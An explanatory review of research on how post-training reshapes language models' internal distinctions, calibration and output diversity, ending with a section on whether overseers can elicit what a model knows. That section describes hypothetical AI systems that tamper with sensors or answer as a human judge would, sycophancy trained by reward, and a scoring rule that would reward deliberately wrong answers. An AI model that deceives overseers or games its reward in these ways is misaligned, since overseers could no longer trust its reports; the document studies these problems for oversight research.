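Suppose a marker sometimes appears in the text, and the model then earns a point for replying with the right letter, in upper or lower case. The reward depends on the letter (the task variable) but not on its case (a nuisance variable). The model should be 74% sure of the A state after reading either "A" or "a", so any given reply has the same expected reward after both. But to predict the next token well, the model must still tell the two texts apart, because that token is a capital 69% of the time after "A" and 31% after "a".

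The main source Li and colleagues used has three task states and three nuisance states. In the example, the extra nuisance state produces capitals and lower case equally often. This creates a distinction that doesn't affect the prediction of the next token. A reader who is sure the source is in this mixed state expects a capital half the time, and so does a reader who can't decide between the capitals state and the lower-case state. After one more capital, the undecided reader should lean strongly towards capitals, while the other should still expect a capital about half the time.

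### Three measurements and three fates

Li and colleagues compared each post-trained network with its base model on three measures:

- Decodability is how well a linear probe can read the nuisance part of the belief state. They trained a new probe for every network.
- Use is how much the model's reply depends on the nuisance variable. They measured it with pairs of texts that matched in the task variable and differed only in the nuisance variable, so any difference in the reply had to come from the latter.
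- Variance share is how much of the variation in the activations the nuisance variable accounts for.

From these they define three things that can happen to a distinction:

| Fate | Decodability | Use | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | falls | falls | falls |
| Rerouted | stays | falls | often falls |
| Rescaled | stays | stays | falls |

### Who chooses among equally good answers?

A KL penalty preserves the base model's odds among equally rewarded replies, as the formula for the optimum implies. In the example, "A" and "a" always earn the same reward. The base model's odds of "A" to "a" are about 9 to 4 after reading "A" and 4 to 9 after reading "a". The penalized model must keep both ratios, so its reply still depends on the case it has read.

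SFT has no such requirement, because the demonstrator chooses among the equally good replies. If the demonstrator knows the letter state and always replies in capitals, the best imitation is "A" 74% of the time and "B" 26% of the time, whichever case the model has read. A demonstrator who matched the case of the recent text would teach the model to keep using that distinction. Reward without a penalty doesn't determine whether the model replies "A" or "a".

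| Training | Replies after reading "A" | Replies after reading "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A 48%, a 21%, B 21%, b 9% | A 21%, a 48%, B 9%, b 21% |
| Reward with penalty (β = 0.1) | A 69%, a 31% | A 31%, a 69% |
| SFT on capitals | A 74%, B 26% | A 74%, B 26% |
| Reward without penalty | A and a, in any proportion | A and a, in any proportion |

The penalty preserves only preferences the base model already had. In a variant where the replies were new tokens and the reference model had no preference among them, the trained models' replies never depended on the nuisance variable.

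### What happened in the small transformers

Li and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers until their loss almost matched a perfect predictor's, then post-trained them for 5,000 steps. In the table, 1 means no change from the base model. The ranges cover different training methods or versions of a method, and the last two rows come from much longer runs with strong weight decay.

| Training | Decodability, part that affects the next token | Decodability, part that affects only later tokens | Use | Variance share |
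|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Reward with β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| SFT, long, strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reward with β = 0.04, long, strong weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

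SFT gives the clearest case of rerouting. In the main comparison, the part of the nuisance variable that affects the next token kept 0.98 of its decodability, while its use fell to 0.15. The same network still relied on the nuisance variable when it predicted the next token instead of replying, and its response to the variable was then 0.56 of the base model's.

Replies can improve without this loss of use. Training with a reward and a penalty of β = 1 reached almost the same reward as SFT (0.691 against 0.693) and left use at 1.00.

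With a weaker penalty, use fell somewhat, although it would stay at 1 at the theoretical optimum. The odds among the replies that the model favoured were still close to the base model's, so most of the shortfall probably comes from replies that the model rarely gives.

The penalty preserves the base model's odds only if it is strong enough. With GRPO, it stopped doing so as β was lowered past some value between 0.02 and 0.003. Two well-known earlier recipes used 0.04 and 0.001, on either side of that range. The threshold in real training could be quite different, since it depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the run.

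The figure for use without a penalty, 0.53 to 0.67, overstates how much the distinctions affect sampled replies. Within each group of equally good replies, these models almost always gave the same token whatever they had read. Use is measured in log probabilities, so it counts a change in the odds from 500:1 to 100:1, which hardly affects the sampled replies. Someone who can see the token probabilities could therefore recover a distinction that sampling misses.

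Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal example of how a model can answer wrongly even though its scores reveal the right answer. Suppose the right answer is either 0 or 1, and the model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is right and −1 when 1 is right. The model always answers 0 because that answer scores higher, but anyone who sees the scores can work out the right answer. In one small base model, a classifier trained on the final activations did no better on the model's wrong answers than one trained on its output scores. So recovering the right answer from a model's activations doesn't by itself show that the information failed to reach the output.

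### When erasure happened

Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so connections fade unless the training objective maintains them. As a stress test, Li and colleagues set it very high and trained for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000. Under SFT, the decodability of the part that affects only later tokens fell to 0.69 of its original value after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 after 50,000. With a KL penalty, it was still at 0.64 of its original value after the same treatment. They ran each condition only once.

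In all the transformers, the part of the distinctions that affects the next token survived much better than the rest. Because this part affects the base model's next-token probabilities, a KL penalty protects it directly. The other part affects neither the reward nor those probabilities when the model replies, so nothing in the objective preserves it. Adding some ordinary next-token prediction to the penalized stress test raised survival from 0.64 to 0.79.

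Subtle distinctions can weaken well before they disappear. The abstract reports erasure only under prolonged weight decay, which fits the study's transformers better than its recurrent networks, which carry a single running summary from one token to the next. Without any added weight decay, some of the recurrent networks kept only 0.14 to 0.53 of the part that affects only later tokens. Even the transformers lost a quarter or more of it in ordinary SFT, mostly in the first 300 steps.

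A distinction that doesn't affect the reward now may still be needed later. Suppose a source has two hidden bits, each token shows only whether they are equal, and the reward depends on the first. A model that knows the second bit can work out the first from the next token, but without the second bit that token provides no information about the first. On a source with this kind of dependence, the recurrent networks still used the nuisance variable (the one the reward doesn't directly depend on) after every kind of post-training.

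### Small variance is not proof of loss

Activations tend to vary along fewer directions after post-training, which is why researchers often describe it as compression, but the network may not have lost any information. Suppose one neuron is +10 for capitals and −10 for lower case, and the next layer multiplies that value by 1. If training changes the values to +0.1 and −0.1 and the multiplier to 100, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 but the network computes exactly the same thing.

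Li and colleagues shrank the nuisance signal in a trained network tenfold and corrected for this at the output. The signal's share of the variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while its decodability and use stayed the same. Training often produced the same pattern. In 172 runs the variance share fell below a tenth of its original value, and in 153 of those runs decodability stayed at 0.9 or more.

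Some probes would nevertheless miss a signal that is still there. Linear probes are often trained with a penalty on large weights, but they need large weights to read a faint signal. When Li and colleagues shrank a perfectly encoded signal to 3% of its size, an unpenalized probe still had an R² of 0.954, while a penalized one fell to 0.139. Probes kept fixed during training also failed, because training with a KL penalty rotated the signal by 20 to 77 degrees.

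A faint signal does have a practical cost, because it is slow to relearn. Li and colleagues froze each network, trained a new linear output on a task that depends on the nuisance variable, and counted the steps it took to reach 95% of the attainable reward:

| Starting network | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Base model | 154–244 |
| Reward with penalty | 233–432 |
| Reward without penalty | 943–1,932, or not within 2,000 |
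| SFT | not within 2,000 |

Under plain gradient descent, if a signal shrinks to a tenth of its former size, a new output takes about a hundred times as long to learn from it. The output needs a weight ten times as large, and each step changes that weight a tenth as much. In one network, the variance due to a nuisance variable had fallen by a factor of 200. The network still encoded the variable (R² = 0.93), but a new output learned no faster from this network than from an untrained one.

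This is compatible with the fast relearning that Jain and colleagues found, because they retrained the whole network. When Li and colleagues did the same, only two kinds of network learned more slowly than an untrained one. The slowest came from the weight-decay stress test, where the distinction had disappeared. Slow relearning through a new output layer is therefore weak evidence that training has destroyed something.

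### Opposite results without a penalty

Before running their experiments, Li and colleagues predicted that training without a penalty would exaggerate the base model's preferences among equally good replies. A reply that the model already favours in a given context comes up more often, so it gets reinforced more often. The small transformers did this at first, but in all 48 runs on the main source they soon began to produce one token per group, regardless of context.

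The collapse comes from features that different contexts share. An update that makes "A" likelier after one text also makes it likelier after others, and this shared shift can become larger than the preferences specific to each context. When Li and colleagues trained only the output layer, leaving those features unchanged, the collapse did not occur. After a collapse, the token the model repeated matched the base model's average preference in only five of nine cases.

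Language models did the opposite when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. The models read a stream of six letters in three groups of two and were rewarded for naming the right group. Without a penalty, the log odds between equally good letters grew ten- to twentyfold, and no run collapsed. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in the log odds would turn odds of 9 to 4 into about 3,300 to 1, so the model would nearly always reply "A" to "A" and "a" to "a".

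Sampling many replies to one text would show the same uniformity in both kinds of model. Comparing replies to different texts would show that the case now barely affects the small transformers' replies, but affects the language models' replies more than before. Low output diversity can therefore mean either that a distinction no longer affects the answer or that it now completely determines the answer.

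With a penalty, both kinds of model returned to the base model's odds, although the language models first overshot them. At β = 0.3 or more, the language models returned within 1,000 steps. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.04, their log odds grew six- to ninefold, and the one run that Li and colleagues continued took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. A short run with a weak penalty could therefore end while the preferences are still exaggerated. Why the two kinds of model differ without a penalty remains unknown, since neither training length nor the choice of which weights to train explains it.

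### Checks on released models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, had already shown that full-size language models track belief states. They gave six open models streams of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. The models also used these belief states to predict the next token. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations with another one, the prediction changed to match it, but inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

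Li and colleagues repeated the test on three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. The peak R² changed by at most 0.05 for belief states and, apart from three larger changes in the smallest model, by at most 0.06 for the part that affects only later tokens. The effective number of directions along which the activations vary fell by 12% to 19% in the later half of the network. Despite this compression, the share of variance in the part that affects only later tokens rose by 9% to 40%.

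This shows that the models can still track an unfamiliar source after post-training. It is weaker evidence about distinctions such as how likely a fact is to be true, because Qwen's post-training presumably included nothing like these letter streams, and there was no particular reason for it to change how the models handle them.

Evidence from ordinary tasks fits the general picture but can't confirm it. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured the distance between activations for opposite sides of concepts such as refusal. SFT on ordinary tasks reduced this distance, RLVR largely preserved it, and SFT with a KL penalty fell in between. In one model trained on mathematics, the distance for refusal was 0.87 of its original value with a weak penalty and 0.92 with a stronger one. The models' behaviour changed along with these distances. But a smaller distance, like smaller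 variance, could reflect rescaling as easily as lost information.

*GRRR* (2026) separated the weight changes in released models into a part that only rescales existing directions and a part that changes how they connect. Removing the rescaling part lowered performance by at most 4.3 points in 24 of 25 cases. Reinforcement learning had raised MiMo-RL-Zero's score from 9.6 to 49.7 points, but the model scored only 10.5 when just the rescaling part was kept. Changes in how directions connect therefore account for most of what these models gained. This is consistent with rerouting, but the test measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether the old distinctions survived.

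The three outcomes are easiest to tell apart in the artificial sources, where the model gives a single reply that doesn't affect the text that follows. An assistant, however, writes long answers, and each token it writes becomes part of its later input. Li and colleagues used only linear probes, so they may have overestimated erasure by counting distinctions as lost when they survived in a form these probes can't detect. They did not measure how much rerouting or rescaling occurs when developers post-train a model on natural tasks.

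## Can the distinctions be kept in training or restored afterwards?

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Dividing a model's raw scores by one well-chosen number can bring its confidence close to its accuracy. This can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the model scores alike, but further training sometimes can. Lost variety is harder to restore. Prompting recovers part of it, and the methods that recover more need either the base model or a change to training. Several of the most effective methods teach the model something new instead of restoring what the base model had.

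### Temperature scaling

A model turns its raw scores z into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant τ:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A temperature τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which option it ranks first. Researchers choose the τ that gives the right answers the highest probability on a set of questions with known answers. Choosing τ takes little computation and does not change the model's weights.

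A single τ can't correct every distortion. The sharpened model in the earlier example was 95% confident on questions it got right 60% of the time and 99.9% confident on ones it got right 90% of the time. If the questions have two options, a τ of 3.1 lowers the 99.9% to the correct 90% but leaves the 95% at 72%. A τ of 7.3 lowers the 95% to the correct 60% but takes the 99.9% down to 72%. Correcting both requires a separate adjustment for each level of confidence, and even that can't correct a flattened model.

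A temperature fitted on one set of questions can also fail on another. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted τ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of factual questions and used it on a different set. On average, ECE was 0.089 higher on the new set than on the one used for fitting. They explain that the fitted τ reflects the model's accuracy on the first set, and that accuracy differs a great deal between sets.

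### Using the base model instead of known answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose τ without using the correct answers. They run both models on the same multiple-choice questions, keep only the questions on which both choose the same option, and pick the τ that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

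This restriction exists because a base model's confidence applies to its own answer. Suppose the base and post-trained models agree on 80 of 100 questions. On the other 20, the base model is right 6 times and the post-trained model 12 times. If the post-trained model used a calibrated base model's confidence on all 100 questions, its average confidence would be 6 percentage points below its accuracy.

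Luo and colleagues also say that a disagreement pushes the best τ to infinity whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This is true with two options but not always with four, because a finite τ fits best if the base model strongly prefers the post-trained model's close second choice. Still, when they fitted τ for one chat model on disagreements alone, it kept rising.

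The table shows ECE averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

| Model | Uncorrected | τ from the base model | τ from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Fitting τ to the base model worked about as well as fitting it to known answers, partly because each subject had few known answers. The only extra step is to run the base model once over the questions. Fitting only on questions where the models agree has a weakness, because those questions are probably easier than the rest and the right τ for them may not suit the others.

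The base model doesn't have to be related to the post-trained one. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 12B to choose τ for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ECE on a set of medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Gemma supplied only an estimate of how confident a model should be on such questions, and the ranking of GPT-4o's answers still came from GPT-4o, so this can't have restored distinctions that GPT-4o's own base version drew.

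Tan and colleagues take more from the base model. In their first method, the post-trained model writes an answer and the base model reads it. The average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens serves as the confidence. In their second method, they fit a linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations to the base model's, then feed the result to the base model's output layer. Once they have fitted the map, they no longer need to run the rest of the base model. The ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

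| Test | Own probabilities | τ from known answers | Base model reads the answer | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

Known answers from the same dataset worked best on all five tests. But when Tan and colleagues fitted the linear map on one set of factual questions and used it on another, the expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed. The fitted temperature transferred badly.

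They conclude from the linear map that post-training does not entirely destroy information about calibration. A lower ECE alone is weak support for this, because lowering all the confidences would also reduce it. The Brier score is more informative because it also reflects ranking. On TriviaQA the linear map had a worse Brier score than a τ from known answers (0.185 against 0.170), so there is no sign that it improved ranking there. On MMLU the map had the better score (0.150 against 0.202) at a nearly equal ECE, which suggests the activations held information about correctness that the model's own probabilities no longer reflected. Part of that difference may come from how the experimenters measured confidence, since Luo and colleagues' method also changes only the temperature and scored 0.180 on MMLU.

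A base model's confidence doesn't help identify right answers from models that reason at length. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ran responses from five Qwen3 reasoning models through their base versions. The base models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.51, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. The researchers suggest that long reasoning is too unlike the text the base models learned to predict. Agreement among 100 of the reasoning models' own samples was far more useful, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85.

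Drawing a hundred samples per question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues train a small predictor instead. For each training question, they draw as few as two answers and record whether they match. The predictor learns from many such pairs how often a given answer would recur, and then needs only one answer per question. Training requires no known correct answers, but the predictor estimates agreement rather than correctness, so it would still give high confidence to a model that repeats the same false name every time.

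### Training for accurate confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four post-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The loss was the ordinary next-token loss on the letter of the right option. They tested the models on new questions from the same three datasets, and then on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that they had not used in training. Each cell gives the ECE on the same datasets, then on ARC:

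| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 |

Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did on familiar datasets, but only two of them on ARC. It also raised accuracy slightly, and an automated judge rated the fine-tuned models' replies about as highly as the originals'. When Xiao and colleagues also trained on the text of the questions, Tulu 3's accuracy on the familiar datasets rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Its accuracy on ARC was no higher than after the simpler fine-tuning, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets.

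The known answers in this method teach the model how often it is right on questions of this kind, so the experiment can't show whether the model recovered old distinctions or learned new ones. The same is true of the SFT by Xie and colleagues, which raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC and lowered its ECE. Their experiment does show how to limit the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning. Training the model on the published solutions to GSM8K lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training it on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

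Developers can also put confidence into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model write an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the stated chance of being right, q, equals the true chance, p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

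Some scoring rules would fail. Suppose the reward added the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.07 on average if the model reported that confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that many questions could not be answered with certainty. The last two columns average six tests on other subjects:

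| Version and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RLVR, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for confidence, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

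The new reward lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated miscalibration on the training task. On other subjects, ECE was still 0.21, though less than half the figure for ordinary RLVR.

The base model's stated confidence was nearly useless, so the new model did not recover this skill from it. Instead, it learned to put into words information that was already at least partly available. After ordinary RLVR, the token probabilities still ranked answers on the training task with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new model's stated confidence, so rescaling them might have achieved much of the gain on that task. On the other tests, the new reward also improved the ranking.

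### Limiting how far DPO pushes

Because nothing in DPO's loss stops the gap between preferred and rejected answers from growing, Huang and colleagues add a ceiling:

−log σ( min(β · gap, M) )

Once β times the gap reaches M, the pair no longer affects training. M is at most 3.8, and it is lower for prompts where the reference model is unsure. At β = 0.1, the maximum M allows a gap of 38, so it restrains only very long or repeated training.

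The results for Mistral-7B bear this out. Each cell gives the result for ordinary DPO, then for DPO with the ceiling:

| Passes through the data | Confident errors | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630, 1,591 | 0.282, 0.279 | 47.6%, 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890, 1,612 | 0.324, 0.291 | 46.8%, 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409, 1,559 | 0.391, 0.332 | 43.8%, 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137, 1,480 | 0.410, 0.363 | 42.9%, 47.6% |

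The abstract's figure of up to 35.3% fewer confident errors comes from the eighth pass. After one pass, which is closer to normal practice, the reduction was 2.4%. In three other models, it was between 5% and 11% after one pass. The ceiling prevented further damage but didn't undo earlier damage. Mistral-7B began this experiment with far more confident errors than its base version, and its ECE rose during training even with the ceiling.

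Huang and colleagues argue that the problem has to be solved in training, because five defences at inference achieved little. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to express doubt removed 5.6% of confident errors but also lost about a third of the right answers. Contrasting the predictions of middle and late layers removed 8.3% of confident errors, the most of any defence that kept at least 97% of right answers. None of the five uses known answers or the base model, so these results don't conflict with the much larger improvements from recalibration. They suggest that a post-trained model can't reliably catch its own confident errors without outside information.

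### More variety from a finished model

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to ask for several at once. Zhang and colleagues proposed a version of this, called verbalized sampling, alongside their account of raters' taste for typical text. The prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. Even a model that always gives its most typical reply has to produce different jokes when asked for five. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights. However, the model writes the probabilities as text, and they may not match how often the base model would give each joke.

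Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested how much variety related prompts can restore. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters for stories, and a judge model labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. They measured variety as the average entropy of these labels. Asking for several stories in one conversation, with an instruction to vary them, made the post-trained models' stories more varied, but never as varied as the base models'. The gap widened with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories while larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones.

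Another option is to let the two models write together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, start from this trade-off in ten answers to each open-ended request:

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 2.6 | 7.6 |

The method chooses between the base model and the post-trained model for each word. One rule uses the base model whenever its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, because several continuations are plausible in that case. Another rule uses the post-trained model for words such as "and" and "if", which keeps the style coherent. Raising the threshold increases variety but lowers quality.

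Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality over the best competing method at inference, and human raters supported the result. That figure combines many measures, so it doesn't show how much of the base model's diversity was restored. The method needs no training, but both models have to be running. It draws on the base model's preferences more directly than prompting does, because the base model writes the words at the points where it is unsure. But the base model is continuing text that the post-trained model partly wrote, so the mix of answers may differ from what the base model would produce alone.

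Prompting and joint writing both restore some diversity. Karouzos and colleagues therefore went too far in their Olmo 3 study when they claimed that changes at inference cannot restore diversity by themselves. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that such changes cannot fully restore diversity when only the post-trained model is used. Joint writing gets its variety from a second set of weights, and when Springer and colleagues used only the post-trained model, no prompt reached the base model's level.

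### Keeping variety during training

Springer and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the fine-tuning data. Models that fitted the data better wrote less varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. So they try to separate what a reply is about from how the model writes it.

In their method, annotation-anchored training, every pretraining document begins with a short description of its topic, field, events and characters. The model learns to write the description first and then the document. During SFT, each example reply also has a description, but the loss covers only the reply. In use, the model writes a description, then a reply that fits it. The intended result is

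P(reply | prompt) = Σ P_pre(description | prompt) · P_post(reply | prompt, description)

where the first factor comes from pretraining and the second from SFT. Suppose a third of the stories in the pretraining data take place at sea, a third in cities and a third in forests, while 90% of the stories in the SFT data take place in forests. Ordinary SFT would teach the model to set 90% of its stories in forests. The new method should keep the even split and use the SFT data only to improve the writing.

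In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and ordinary SFT. It aims more directly than the other repairs for variety at matching the base model's distribution, but it doesn't guarantee a match, because training on the replies changes weights that also produce the descriptions. Its main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data before pretraining the model on it, so they can't apply the method to an existing model.

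*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that works on existing models. It gives the same model six copies of each prompt, each with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold set by the original model's answers, it also earns a reward for how much it differs in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The threshold stops the model from earning the second reward with strange or irrelevant text.

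Across 100 requests for a shade of blue, the original Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades and the trained model gave 40. On a broader set of creative and scientific tasks, the trained model's answers were about 76% further apart in meaning than those from the best earlier training method. Its average score on general ability tests was 10 points higher than the original model's. The trained model gives a single ordinary answer when the prompt doesn't include a role.

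This training rewards variety whether or not the base model had it. Suppose a base model would say "navy" 40% of the time and "cerulean" 2% of the time. The reward is higher when the six roles name different shades, and nothing in it preserves the 20-to-1 ratio. The KL penalty also keeps the new model close to the original Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, rather than to the base model.

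## Can overseers learn what a model knows from its base version?

A model's base version can show overseers some of what the model knows, mainly facts it learned in pretraining that post-training taught it not to state. It is a poor guide to skills that post-training added, and its answers are only indirect evidence of what the deployed model believes. It is also biased toward likely text, which is not always true.

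### Answering as a judge would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera could produce a perfect-looking video. To predict that video, the system must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. People could reject such plans if they could get the system to report what it represents. Getting it to do so is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

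The obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions about scenes that people can check. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different strategies would get full marks on those scenes. A direct translator puts into words what the system has worked out. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. A comparison in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows where they differ, when someone asks whether the diamond is still there:

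| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond | Yes | No |

If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies those mistakes. The center received 197 proposed solutions and awarded $274,000, but it describes possible counterexamples to the main types of proposal. One idea was to reward answers that vary with the system's internal state, since the human simulator answers "yes" in both rows. But a system could earn that reward by using its internal state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers, without making them more honest.

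Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the answer the system considers most probable. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a model learns to predict the labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible under this feedback will predict the engineer's verdicts, including the mistakes. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtler bugs later, a model that looks for bugs and one that predicts the engineer's verdicts can get the same feedback in training.

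In that second case, the theorem shows only that training may produce the dishonest model. It assumes a training method that doesn't favour any one of the models that perform equally well, whereas real training tends to favour simpler solutions, and honesty might be the simpler one. It also covers only feedback on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect activations.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to separate the two strategies by describing in each training prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to one-digit sums, even wrong ones. When then told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without these descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed to learn the pattern, and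 one-digit sums are very different from problems whose answers people can't check.

### The appeal of the base version

Preference training resembles the diamond example, because raters reward answers they believe. A base model hasn't been trained on raters' feedback, so it hasn't learned from them to say what they would approve of. Its confidence also tends to match its accuracy, but this is often no longer the case after post-training.

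A base model can give false answers for a different reason. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a language model will deny a fact it "knows" if a denial is the more probable continuation. In an extreme case, it would say in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish. Overseers can try to make the true answer the likely one by showing the model worked examples with correct answers, but this doesn't help with questions that nobody can answer reliably.

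### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label its own examples and then train on them. (They are not the team that proposed CoT-Pass@K.) Each example is a claim to mark true or false, such as "this solution to the problem is correct". Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. The score of a set of labels is

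U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. To find each probability, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and read off how likely the model finds the label.

An example in the paper has four claims. One says that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another says the reverse. The third says that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests that check it, and the fourth says the reverse. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

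| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 0.50 | 0 | −139 |
| All four claims are true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.) The first set beats the second because one idea, harmlessness, explains all its labels. Marking everything true scores even higher here, because a run of identical labels is easy to continue. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly:

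1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

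At the start, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5, and after a thousand steps the chance is about 2%. Keeping some of these changes early helps the search recover from poor starting labels. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### Results with and without human labels

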